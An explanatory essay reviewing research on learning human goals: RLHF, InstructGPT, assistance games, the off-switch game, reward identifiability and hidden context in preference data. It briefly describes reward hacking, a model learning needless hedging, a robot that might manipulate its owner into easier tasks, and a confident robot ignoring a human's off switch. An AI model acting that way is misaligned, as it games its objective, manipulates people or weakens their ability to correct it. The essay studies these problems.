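This proof is correct, but it shows very little, because the set amounts to the complete table of verdicts that Yudkowsky said nobody could write. It remains unclear whether a reward model could learn a good enough substitute from a realistic number of judgements. Leike and colleagues similarly say that the model would need enough capacity and data, and would have to generalise correctly to new cases. They stress that carrying out their proposal would not guarantee alignment. They also leave aside whose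 preferences a system should follow.

They are particularly worried about a reward model that captures only most of a goal, since a system may then find a solution that is bad in ways the model misses. They say this kind of reward hacking may be the approach's greatest weakness.

Leike and colleagues propose *recursive reward modelling* for results that people can't judge alone. In this approach, systems trained on easier tasks help people judge harder ones. If someone is training a system to write a fantasy novel, reading every draft would take far too long, so other systems could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. But this brings back the problem of the incomplete list. If nobody thinks to check whether the book is funny, training may make it more or less so. They hope that another system could point out what the list has missed.

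They also mention that a system competent at a broad range of real-world tasks may already have learned concepts such as fairness and what other people believe. Learning from human feedback would then be easier, because the feedback would only have to pick out the right concepts rather than teach them from scratch.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT by applying the method to GPT-3, a language model its customers were already using. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages. The researchers wanted it to do what its users intended, including what they would usually leave unsaid, such as that the answer should be true.

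To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. Ranking saves effort because a single ordering of nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons. Most of the prompts came from customers, so the contractors had to infer what each customer wanted. They skipped a prompt if the task was very unclear.

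The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, which shows that a bigger model is not necessarily better at doing what people want. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often in tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt (21% against 41%). These gains are large, but they came from the example answers as well as the comparisons.

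The models also seem to have learned something more general than the contractors' individual choices. More than 96% of the training data was in English, yet InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though it often answered in English. Ouyang and colleagues showed this with selected examples and did not measure how often it happened. They also tested whether reward models could predict the choices of contractors whose data they had not trained on. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose data they had seen. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

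In at least one case, however, a model seems to have learned a criterion without its purpose. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to reward humility about uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed factors such as the size and density of the cannonball. The researchers suspect that contractors tended to reward hedging and that the reward model picked this up. People value humility because false confidence misleads them, and it would not have misled anyone to say that the pumpkin would break.

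The contractors also did not know how customers would use the answers. The researchers first asked them to mark potentially harmful answers, but dropped this question because it required too much guesswork. For example, an insulting sentence may do harm in a chatbot but be useful for training a filter that detects insults. The researchers replaced the question with narrower proxies, such as whether an answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

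Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model with the preferences of their contractors, most of whom were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and not with "human values" in general. The researchers' own preferences also mattered, because they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases. Customers influenced the result by supplying the prompts, and OpenAI had drawn those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Customers and their users may also want different things. For instance, a company might want a model that keeps people on its website for as long as possible.

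The experiment therefore shows that people much like the contractors, reading the same prompts under similar instructions, prefer the model's answers. This is good evidence that the model does what its user intends when the prompt contains most of what matters, as in a request for a short story about a frog. It is weaker evidence when the right answer depends on who is asking and why.

Developers now combine human comparisons with automatic checks and written criteria. This leaves less for the comparisons to achieve, because a program can check a sum and a written rule can forbid an insult. Written criteria are not entirely new, since the contractors in both experiments worked from written instructions. But neither addition shows that ordinary human judgement is good enough for the remaining work, and the emphasis on better oversight in Google DeepMind's safety plan suggests that it may not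 be.

### Assistance games

Russell and his colleagues question whether a machine should have a finished objective. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes Russell's view that "putting in values" is exactly the mistake to avoid, because values are so hard to get right. Russell wants machines to learn to predict what each person prefers while treating those predictions as highly uncertain.

The formal version is an *assistance game*. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward:

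R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ is a *reward parameter* that encodes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only probabilities for the possible values of θ and updates them as it watches what the human does. The robot can score well only by serving the human's goal, so it has a reason to learn what that goal is.

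An assistance game differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. First, a robot in an assistance game tries to get coffee for a person who drinks it every morning, whereas a robot that adopted that person's reward function would try to get coffee for itself. Second, the human has a reason to teach the robot. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as well as they can for their own purposes, but that can be a poor way to show a robot what they want.

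Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with paperclips and staples. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human who considered only this step would make two staples. But a robot that expects this will read two staples as a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gives up 0.02 in the first step and gains 4.1 in the second.

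The robot may also have a reason to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human stop it. The same reasoning applies to the jigsaw. The robot can move it, leave it, or ask before choosing. Suppose moving it scores 10 points if guests are coming and loses 20 if they aren't, because somebody is still working on it. Leaving it scores 0 either way.

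If the robot puts the chance of guests at 60%, moving the jigsaw is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Without asking, it should therefore leave the jigsaw alone, which is worth 0. If it asks an owner who always answers correctly, it moves the jigsaw only when guests are coming, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so asking is the best option. The table also shows what happens when the robot is more certain, and when the owner gives the wrong answer one time in five.

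| Robot's estimate that guests are coming | Move without asking | Leave it | Ask a reliable owner | Ask an owner who is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, a robot that lets them decide never does worse than one that acts alone. It does strictly better whenever it thinks the action might help but might also do harm. The advantage disappears as the robot becomes certain. If the human also makes mistakes, a confident robot does better by not asking, as the last column shows. This is sometimes right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is confidently wrong about its goal would ignore an adult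 for the same reason, so the robot's uncertainty has to be realistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, because the simple patterns in the original are rarely realistic.

Asking also helps only with possibilities the robot can represent. If θ can encode only whether guests are coming, the robot will not ask about the cat, however uncertain it is about θ. The designer no longer has to choose the goal, but still has to supply a set of possible goals that includes it.

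For years, researchers tested assistance games only on very small problems, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tests them in a version of the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible plans. The paper presents assistance games as a replacement for RLHF, which it criticises for rewarding answers that get high ratings in a single turn and so discouraging clarifying questions.

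A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the player's actions and the rewards separately, and used these predictions to plan ahead. With a simulated player, the new assistant raised the completed share of the house from about 71% to 80% and cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158. Real players also needed fewer actions with it, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. In one example, the assistant built the walls too high. When the player removed a single block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

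This is impressive evidence that a machine can infer a detailed goal from what a person does. But the goal is a complete plan that earns one point per correct block. The plan doesn't include why anyone wants the house, and the simulated player knows the plan from the start. People often work out what they want as they go along. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) found that an assistant that ignores this can leave a person worse off than no assistant would. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change between rounds, but only in a sequence fixed in advance. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the original assumption that the human knows the objective.

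### What would have to be true

- For comparisons to teach a goal that nobody has written down, judges must be able to see the circumstances that make a result good or bad. Their choices must also rule out other goals that would explain the same choices.
- For a model that contractors prefer to be one that does what its users intend, the contractors must be able to infer a user's purpose from the prompt. The reward model must also receive the information they relied on.
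- For reward modelling to solve specification problems in general, people must be able to judge results they couldn't produce, with help if necessary. The reward model must learn their intentions from an affordable amount of feedback, and stay accurate on behaviour that nobody has judged while a system searches for high scores.
- For written criteria to fill the gaps, people must be able to put into words enough of what they recognise, and a system must apply those words with their point in mind.
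- For an assistance game to work outside a simulation, people must have a goal that they know, or at least one that their behaviour reveals. The machine must include that goal among the possibilities, have a roughly correct model of how people act and make mistakes, and be able to ask without costing them more than the answer is worth.

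## Can a goal be recovered from what people do and choose?

Collecting more of a person's choices often helps rule out other goals that would explain them, but some ambiguity would remain even if a machine could watch the person forever. Researchers call a reward function *identifiable* from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would distinguish it from the alternatives. Whether a reward function is identifiable depends on the kind of data, how well the machine models people's mistakes, and whether people have a single reward function to find.

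### Four plates and a wet floor

Suppose a robot watches a parent clear four plates from the table every evening. If she carries all four at once, she breaks one 10% of the time. If she makes two trips, she never breaks any, but it takes longer. She usually carries all four at once.

She may hate breaking plates but think the risk is worth taking. Say she gets 10 points for carrying all four safely and loses 40 if one breaks, so carrying all four is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 points on average. Or she may not mind breakages, and get 5 points whether or not a plate breaks. Two trips are worth 3 points in both cases.

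| Reward function | Two trips | All four, dry floor (10% breakage) | All four, wet floor (50% breakage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds breakages (10 if safe, −40 if one breaks) | 3 | 5 | −15 |
| Doesn't mind (5 either way) | 3 | 5 | 5 |

On a dry floor, the robot can't tell the two reward functions apart by watching the parent. Inverse reinforcement learning often assumes that people choose better options more often, following the same kind of formula as the Bradley–Terry model. If carrying all four plates at once scores 2 points more than making two trips, she would do it 88% of the time under either reward function, so even her lapses don't help the robot distinguish them. On a wet floor, a parent who minds breakages would make two trips, but a robot that had learned the other reward function would still carry all four and break a plate every other evening.

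### What unlimited data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions cannot be distinguished using various kinds of data. They group together all the reward functions that would produce the same data, since a machine might learn any of them. They then ask whether all the functions in a group would also lead to the same result in use, in which case the ambiguity is harmless.

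The plates illustrate one source of ambiguity, which is that points can move between the possible results of an action as long as the average stays the same. Another is *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the machine leaves:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the state that follows. Φ assigns a number to each state, and γ, the discount rate, is the present value of a point received one step later. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 while the robot is holding a plate and 0 otherwise. The robot gains 9 extra points for picking up a plate and loses 10 for putting it down a step later. The later loss counts for 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the two cancel and the best plan stays the same.

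A machine also can't learn from demonstrations what people would want in situations that could not arise while it was watching. If the household has no cat, the robot will never learn from the parent whether to move a sleeping cat.

Comparisons can do much better. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a judge compares short clips of every kind, including single steps, the comparisons determine the reward for everything that can happen in that environment. In the kitchen, the judge would see a clip in which the plates arrive safely and another in which a plate breaks, and would react differently to them. If the judge compares only complete attempts from the starting point, some shaping ambiguity returns.

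The proof requires the judge to make mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people err more often when two options are close, so the frequency of errors shows how much better one option is. A judge who never erred might reveal only that a safe delivery is better than a breakage, which is true whether a breakage loses 1 point or 40. But the robot's best choice on a wet floor depends on the size of that penalty. If the penalty is 1 point, carrying all four earns 4.5 points on average and beats two trips; if it is 40, carrying all four averages −15. The result therefore depends on people erring in exactly the way the model assumes, and on their comparing each pair often enough to reveal their error rate.

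For most kinds of data, the ambiguity does no harm if the machine only needs the best policy and works in the environment where it learned. Carrying all four plates across a dry floor is the best choice under both reward functions in the table, so a robot can be useful on an ordinary evening without knowing why the parent carries them all at once. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that demonstrations from someone who fits the noisy-choice model reveal how every policy in that environment ranks, not only which is best. This is a strong result in favour of learning from behaviour.

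### When the surroundings change

The guarantee no longer holds when the effects of actions change. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can then assign any value to the action in its new setting. For instance, a reward function can fit the parent's behaviour on a dry floor but make carrying four plates across a wet one score 100 points. It gives 218.75 points for a breakage and −18.75 for a safe delivery. These average 5 on the dry floor, where plates break 10% of the time, and 100 on the wet floor, where they break half the time.

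Skalse and Abate show that even a slight difference in the effects of actions in one state can make the learned reward function as far from the true one as their measure of distance allows. A change in the discount rate can do the same. With the shaping bonus above, a robot that values a point received one step later at 0.5 points instead of 0.9 would gain 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4 points by picking up a plate and putting it down again, so it might well do this repeatedly.

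These theorems rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that a learned reward function will usually fail. When several reward functions fit the data, the result depends on which ones the learning method favours, and few methods would favour one that gives 218.75 points for broken crockery. But a method that favours simple functions might well choose 5 points either way over the parent's real preferences, because one number is simpler than two.

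The strongest version of the result also assumes that the reward can depend on what happens after an action. If it could depend only on the current state and the action, points could not move between outcomes in this way. The assumption fits goals such as not breaking a plate, which depend on what happens after the action.

Skalse and colleagues suggest reducing the ambiguity with data from several environments. If the robot could work out from the parent's choices that carrying all four is worth 5 on a dry floor and −15 on a wet one, it would have two equations with two unknowns, and the only solution would be 10 for a safe delivery and −40 for a breakage. This is a good remedy when designers know what to vary, but in this case they would have to think of wet floors.

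### Wants and mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the robot has a correct model of how people act on what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They also imagine a machine that can already predict exactly what a person would do in every situation, so it would learn nothing from watching her for longer or in more environments.

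They describe the person as a reward function R, which encodes what she wants, combined with a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all her skills, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour π when p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can explain any behaviour. A planner that ignores its reward function and always produces the behaviour π will produce π for any reward function R.

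Suppose the parent clears the plates, leaves the jigsaw alone, and always forgets to wash the frying pan. At least four explanations fit everything she does:

| What she wants (R) | How she chooses (p) | What a robot would do if it pursued R competently |
|---|---|---|
| A clean kitchen and an intact jigsaw | Sensibly, with some lapses | Clear the plates, wash the pan and leave the jigsaw |
| The exact opposite | By getting what she wants as wrong as she would otherwise get it right | Leave the mess and break up the jigsaw |
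| Nothing | By fixed habits that have nothing to do with her wants | Anything |
| To do exactly what she does | By taking whichever action scores highest at that moment | Copy her, including the forgotten pan |

The second explanation works because two minus signs cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann define the opposite planner, −p, as a planner that treats every reward function as if its sign were reversed, so (−p)(−R) = p(R). Someone who wants a jigsaw broken but tends to do the opposite of what she wants behaves just like someone who wants it intact and is fairly good at getting what she wants.

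The differences between these explanations matter when the robot uses the reward function to make its own plans. If it only had to predict or imitate the parent, any of them would be enough. Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* defines *ambitious value learning* as learning from behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what people care about, so that a machine can pursue it better than they could. This utility function is in effect a reward function that may depend on history. To do better than people, the machine has to know which of their actions were mistakes.

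### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same facts, and they normally prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this principle would pick out the right explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function.

If a program specifies a planner and a reward function that explain her behaviour, it can also produce that behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But the strange explanations are hardly more complicated than the behaviour. The one in which she wants nothing needs only the program for her behaviour and an instruction to ignore the reward. The one in which she wants to do exactly what she does needs only that program and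 a rule that gives 1 point for her actual action and 0 for any other. These explanations are therefore among the simplest.

The sensible explanation of a person's behaviour probably isn't simple, because it has to record which of her actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. Her behaviour alone doesn't settle either question. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate how much detail this takes with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of what those people wanted would have to specify how strong the effect was for each person, and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

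The claim about the sensible explanation is a conjecture, which the paper argues for but does not prove. The rest of the argument also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest program. But the case against simplicity holds without the conjecture, because reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra symbols. A preference for short programs therefore can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

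Their poker example shows how an ordinary action can support opposite conclusions about a person's goal. Alice holds a strong hand that Bob can beat only if he has two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding, so they compare hands. If she wants Bob's money, she may have judged from the cards that she would probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she may have judged from his confidence that she would probably lose.

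Observing Alice's brain might settle the question by showing whether she was reasoning about the cards or about Bob, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an observer would first have to know which parts of it represented what. Watching her play other games would also help in practice, but only because observers already assume a lot about how people pursue what they want.

### Assumptions that people share

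Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs *normative assumptions* about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that it can't get these from observation alone. They connect this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be purely from what is.

One reply is that people already have such assumptions and could supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann partly agree. People often reach the same conclusions about what someone wants and what mistakes they make. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn by observation.

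This reply works well against the strangest explanations. If designers assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, they can rule out the explanation that the parent wants to break up the jigsaw. They need another assumption to rule out the explanation that she wants to do exactly what she does, because it implies that she never makes a mistake. They could assume that people mostly care about results and sometimes choose badly. Few people would object to either assumption.

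People agree much less about particular mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study that found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect how people assess their own values. A machine that used one person's view of what counts as a mistake would therefore partly reflect that person's culture, personality and recent conversations.

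The shared assumptions rule out monstrous goals but often don't settle the cases where context matters. For example, they don't determine whether the parent leaves the frying pan because she forgets it or because she would rather spend the time with her children. The robot could ask her, but it would then have to assume that her words are a more reliable guide to what she wants than her actions. In the discussion of his essay, Shah calls this a better assumption than most, though it could still be wrong. People say they want to be free from manipulation, for example, but might be better off if they let a machine argue with them about their values.

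In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a more systematic assumption, *resource rationality*, which treats many apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited time and thought. A habit, for instance, saves someone from planning every action afresh. On this view, a machine should give more weight to decisions people make after long thought, and it has no reason to model people as working hard to defeat their own wishes.

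Resource rationality is a promising way to exclude the reversed explanation without listing every human bias, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that it *may* avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also objected that one version, which treats biases as the best solution in the environment where people evolved, assumes that people's goals match what evolution selected for.

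### A wrong model of human error

A designer who accepts all this will include a model of how people make mistakes, and the model will be wrong in places. Suppose washing the frying pan takes the parent 3 points of effort tonight, and having it clean is worth 5 points tomorrow. Like many people, she gives too much weight to the present, counting everything after today at half its value.

Tonight, washing the pan is worth −3 + 0.5 × 5 = −0.5 to her, so she leaves it. She sincerely intends to wash it tomorrow, because tonight she counts both the future effort and the future benefit at half, which gives 0.5 × (−3 + 5) = 1. But tomorrow she faces the same choice and leaves it again. A robot that assumes she weighs today and tomorrow equally will conclude that a clean pan is worth less than 3 points to her, and will become more confident of this the longer it watches.

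Skalse and Abate calculated how much error of this kind inverse reinforcement learning can tolerate. If the machine needs only the best policy, the noisy-choice model works for anyone who takes every possible action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. But if the machine has to rank all policies correctly, the only error the model tolerates is a wrong estimate of how noisy people's choices are. A model that assumes people always choose perfectly tolerates no error.

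The parent doesn't meet even the generous condition, because she usually leaves the pan, which is the worse choice. The machine can handle random slips much more easily than habits that always push choices in the same direction, and psychologists have documented many such habits.

Designers can add known biases to the model. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, had a machine infer people's preferences and their bias towards the present at the same time. Experiments that Skalse and Abate cite found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that better models reduce those errors. Designers have to know which biases to include, however, and an attempt to learn people's biases from data instead ran into serious practical difficulties.

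Models can also be wrong about what people knew or could have done. If the parent puts a plate in a distant cupboard because the near one is locked, a robot with no information about the lock may infer that the parent prefers the distant cupboard. According to Skalse and Abate, earlier research showed that mistakes about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic.

### Whether there is one reward to find

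All these methods assume that people have a reward function, even if it is hard to see. Armstrong has also questioned this assumption, suggesting that people have partial models of the world, each with clear preferences, whose concepts make good sense only in familiar situations. A person's overall reward function would then have to be constructed from these models, and she couldn't simply report it.

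He imagines a machine that asks someone what they really want. They say they are sure they want money. If the machine assumes, as assistance games do, that people know their own reward function, it has no reason to ask anything else and will start maximising money. If it assumes that people have only partial models, it will test the answer with unusual cases, for instance by asking whether they would still want the money if they couldn't buy anything with it and everyone despised them.

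More data about past behaviour cannot reveal a preference that a person has not yet formed. The parent may have firm views about breaking up a jigsaw but none about whether a robot may finish it for her until someone asks, and the way they ask may affect what she decides. Kanwal and Tran argue more generally that people form preferences partly through interaction, including with AI systems, so a machine may change the preferences it is meant to learn.

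In the discussion of his essay, Shah defends the idea of a true utility function by arguing that one could, in principle, rank every possible course of action, take the best, and find a utility function that recommends it. Such a function exists if the ranking does. But somebody would have to make the ranking, which brings back Yudkowsky's endless table of verdicts and the problem of incomparable options. Shah also lets the machine have unlimited data, including records of how a person behaves in simulated worlds with false memories. Another participant objected that somebody with different memories may become a different person with different values.

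Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong starting point. A preference only ranks one option above another, and without the reason for it, a machine is unlikely to extend it to new cases in a way the person would endorse. If the parent wants the jigsaw left alone, she may be thinking of her daughter's feelings or of the mess, and those reasons lead to different decisions once her daughter says she is bored with it.

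Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose to model a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several standards, such as kindness and tidiness, then weighs these standards against each other as far as she can in that context, and finally acts. Standards like kindness are "thick" concepts because they describe something as well as praise it, unlike a "thin" concept such as "better". They suggest that language models may have learned roughly how people use many thick concepts, and could supply part of such a model. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) also calls for "thick models of value", which would distinguish lasting values from passing preferences and apply them in new areas.

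A richer model of what people want is also harder to learn. Bowling and colleagues proved that a reward that depends on the whole history can express many more goals, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it also makes it more ambiguous which reward explains a person's choices. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may prefer apples, or they may assign 1 point to that exact sequence and nothing to any other history. The three-stage model has more hidden parts than an ordinary reward function, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may not reveal them.

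One proposal would replace preferences as the target for a general-purpose assistant with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. The assistant would then have a target even when its user's preferences are missing or contradictory. But people would still have to convey what a good assistant does in cases nobody discussed, so the proposal doesn't by itself solve the problem of context.

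### How common the shortcut is

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. The team, led from Google Research, answered a fixed set of questions about each paper. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% used utility maximisation, and 91% did not specify whose values they were discussing.

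Some of these figures are less surprising given how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. They started from four influential papers and selected from work that cited them up to 2024. Three of the four, including the backflip and InstructGPT papers, are about learning from human preferences or feedback, so the sample was bound to include many methods that maximise a learned reward. The reviewers also agreed only 53% of the time on whether a paper's account of values was thin or thick, compared with about 86% on whether it relied on preferences or principles. The review is good evidence that researchers in this tradition rarely explain how preferences relate to values, but it didn't test whether their systems failed as a result.

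### When an approximation is enough

Many of these researchers could reply that they don't need a complete account of human values. Economists have long inferred what people want from what they buy, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call this "an often acceptable approximation". Shah similarly says of ambitious value learning that a machine with a slightly wrong utility function might do almost as well as a machine with the right one.

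Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a version of this defence. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or check their mathematics homework, they usually know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort. A single number can then represent their preferences reasonably well, and a system limited to such settings can do only limited damage if the number is wrong. They note that RLHF mostly operates in this way, since it measures how well an answer follows an instruction, not whether the answer improves someone's life overall.

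They object to using the same reward function across contexts. One solution is to make the reward depend on the context as well as the state, so that a household robot would score the same state differently on an ordinary evening and at a dinner party. But if the robot adds up its rewards over time, it has a reason to seek out the contexts that offer the highest rewards. For example, it might persuade its owner to ask for easier tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such rewards may be good enough for systems with limited scope, and suggest that more general systems should have no preference among different series of contexts. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this in at scale.

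The defence is therefore convincing for a robot that clears one family's table under familiar conditions, and it explains how RLHF can be so useful despite the theorems. It is much weaker for a system in unfamiliar situations, because two reward functions that agree almost perfectly on past behaviour can disagree completely there. The size of that disagreement cannot be predicted from how well the approximation works under familiar conditions.

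## What happens to context that the judge has but the reward model never sees?

Suppose guests come to dinner on 30% of evenings, and the person judging clips of the household robot always knows which evenings. When guests are coming, she prefers the clip in which the robot moves the jigsaw from the dining table onto a board. Otherwise, she prefers the clip in which it leaves the jigsaw alone. She never makes a mistake. But the reward model receives only the clips and her choices, so it learns that she prefers leaving the jigsaw alone 70% of the time. It gives that clip the higher score on every evening, including when guests need the table.

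Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a person's judgement but that the reward model doesn't receive. They write the value of an option as u(a, z), where a is what the reward model receives, such as a clip or an answer, and z is the hidden context. The judge responds to both, but the reward model has to give each option a single score, û(a), regardless of z.

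### Where hidden context comes from

The dinner guests are a case of *partial observability*, in which the person can observe something that the machine can't. Combining *multiple objectives* has the same effect. If developers ask some judges which answer is more helpful and others which is less harmful, and then pool the choices, the reward model is trained without a record of which question each judge answered. Pooling the choices of *diverse annotators* hides who made each one. Siththaranjan and colleagues also include *irrationality*, treating a judge's momentary lapse as another value of z.

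This definition of z is broad enough for one theorem to cover all four cases. It includes both a lapse and a dinner party, although the robot should ignore the lapse and act on the dinner party. The definition also fits the reward model's situation, since anonymous choices don't show which kind of z affected them.

### Students who need financial aid

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college. It asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This is slightly better for most students and much worse for those who can't afford college without it.

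Suppose 80% of users prefer other content by 1 point, and the remaining 20%, the low-income students, prefer the aid information by 10 points. The aid information is worth more on average, because 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. But if all users choose what is better for them, other content wins 80% of the comparisons. To match that 80%, the reward model scores other content higher by ln 4 ≈ 1.386. It would do the same if the low-income students preferred the aid information by 1,000 points, because each of them would still make only one choice.

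As with the broken plates, users' mistakes would give some information about how strongly they feel. If all users erred exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the high-income users would pick other content only 73% of the time, and its share of all choices would fall to 58%. The gap would shrink to 0.34 points, but the wrong option would still rank higher.

If users could instead rate each answer with a number that measured its true value to them, ordinary regression would recover the average of those values. But users would all have to use the same scale, and anyone who wanted more influence could exaggerate their ratings.

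### Borda count

With more than two options, the result is less obvious. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average chance that a judge prefers an option to one of the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the 18th century.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers who study voting, gives a short proof that an option with more wins must end up with a higher score. Training adjusts an option's score until the model's predicted wins for it match its actual wins, averaged over all its comparisons. Raising a score always raises the predicted wins, so matching more actual wins requires a higher score.

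The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen options and a model that can give each option any score. Real reward models have limited data and use one network to score every option, so they follow the Borda count only approximately.

An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how far this can be from the average value. Three groups of judges compare answers A, B and C:

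| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of judges | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30% of judges | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% of judges | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Average chance of beating another answer | 60% | 65% | 25% |

A has by far the highest average value, and 60% of judges prefer it to each of the others. But B beats C 90% of the time, which raises B's Borda count above A's, so the reward model ranks B first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known faults of Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that would win every head-to-head vote.

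If the judges had never seen answer C, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40%. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers were compared. Halpern and colleagues think this matters particularly for language models, which tend to produce the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Adding a second version of C would raise B's count to 73% and leave A's at 60%, without adding any information about what anyone wants.

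Developers often keep only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the rest. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head votes each option wins and would put A first here. In the financial aid example, discarding the minority's choices would make things worse, because the data would no longer show that a fifth of users disagreed.

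### When averaging is good enough

Hidden context does not change the order of two options if judges prefer the same one in every context. For example, if judges prefer an unbroken plate to a broken one whoever is coming to dinner, the unbroken plate beats everything the broken one beats, and so has the higher Borda count. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses this property to learn safe behaviour from people who disagree about other things. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda count and the average value give the same ranking when hidden context acts like random noise that affects every option equally, which helps explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

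When Borda count and the average differ, the average is not always the better guide. Borda count replaces the strength of a preference with a rank, so it gives less weight to extreme views. That hurts the students who need a grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that following whoever feels most strongly could be quite dangerous. According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable answers, and its critics say that this rewards blandness.

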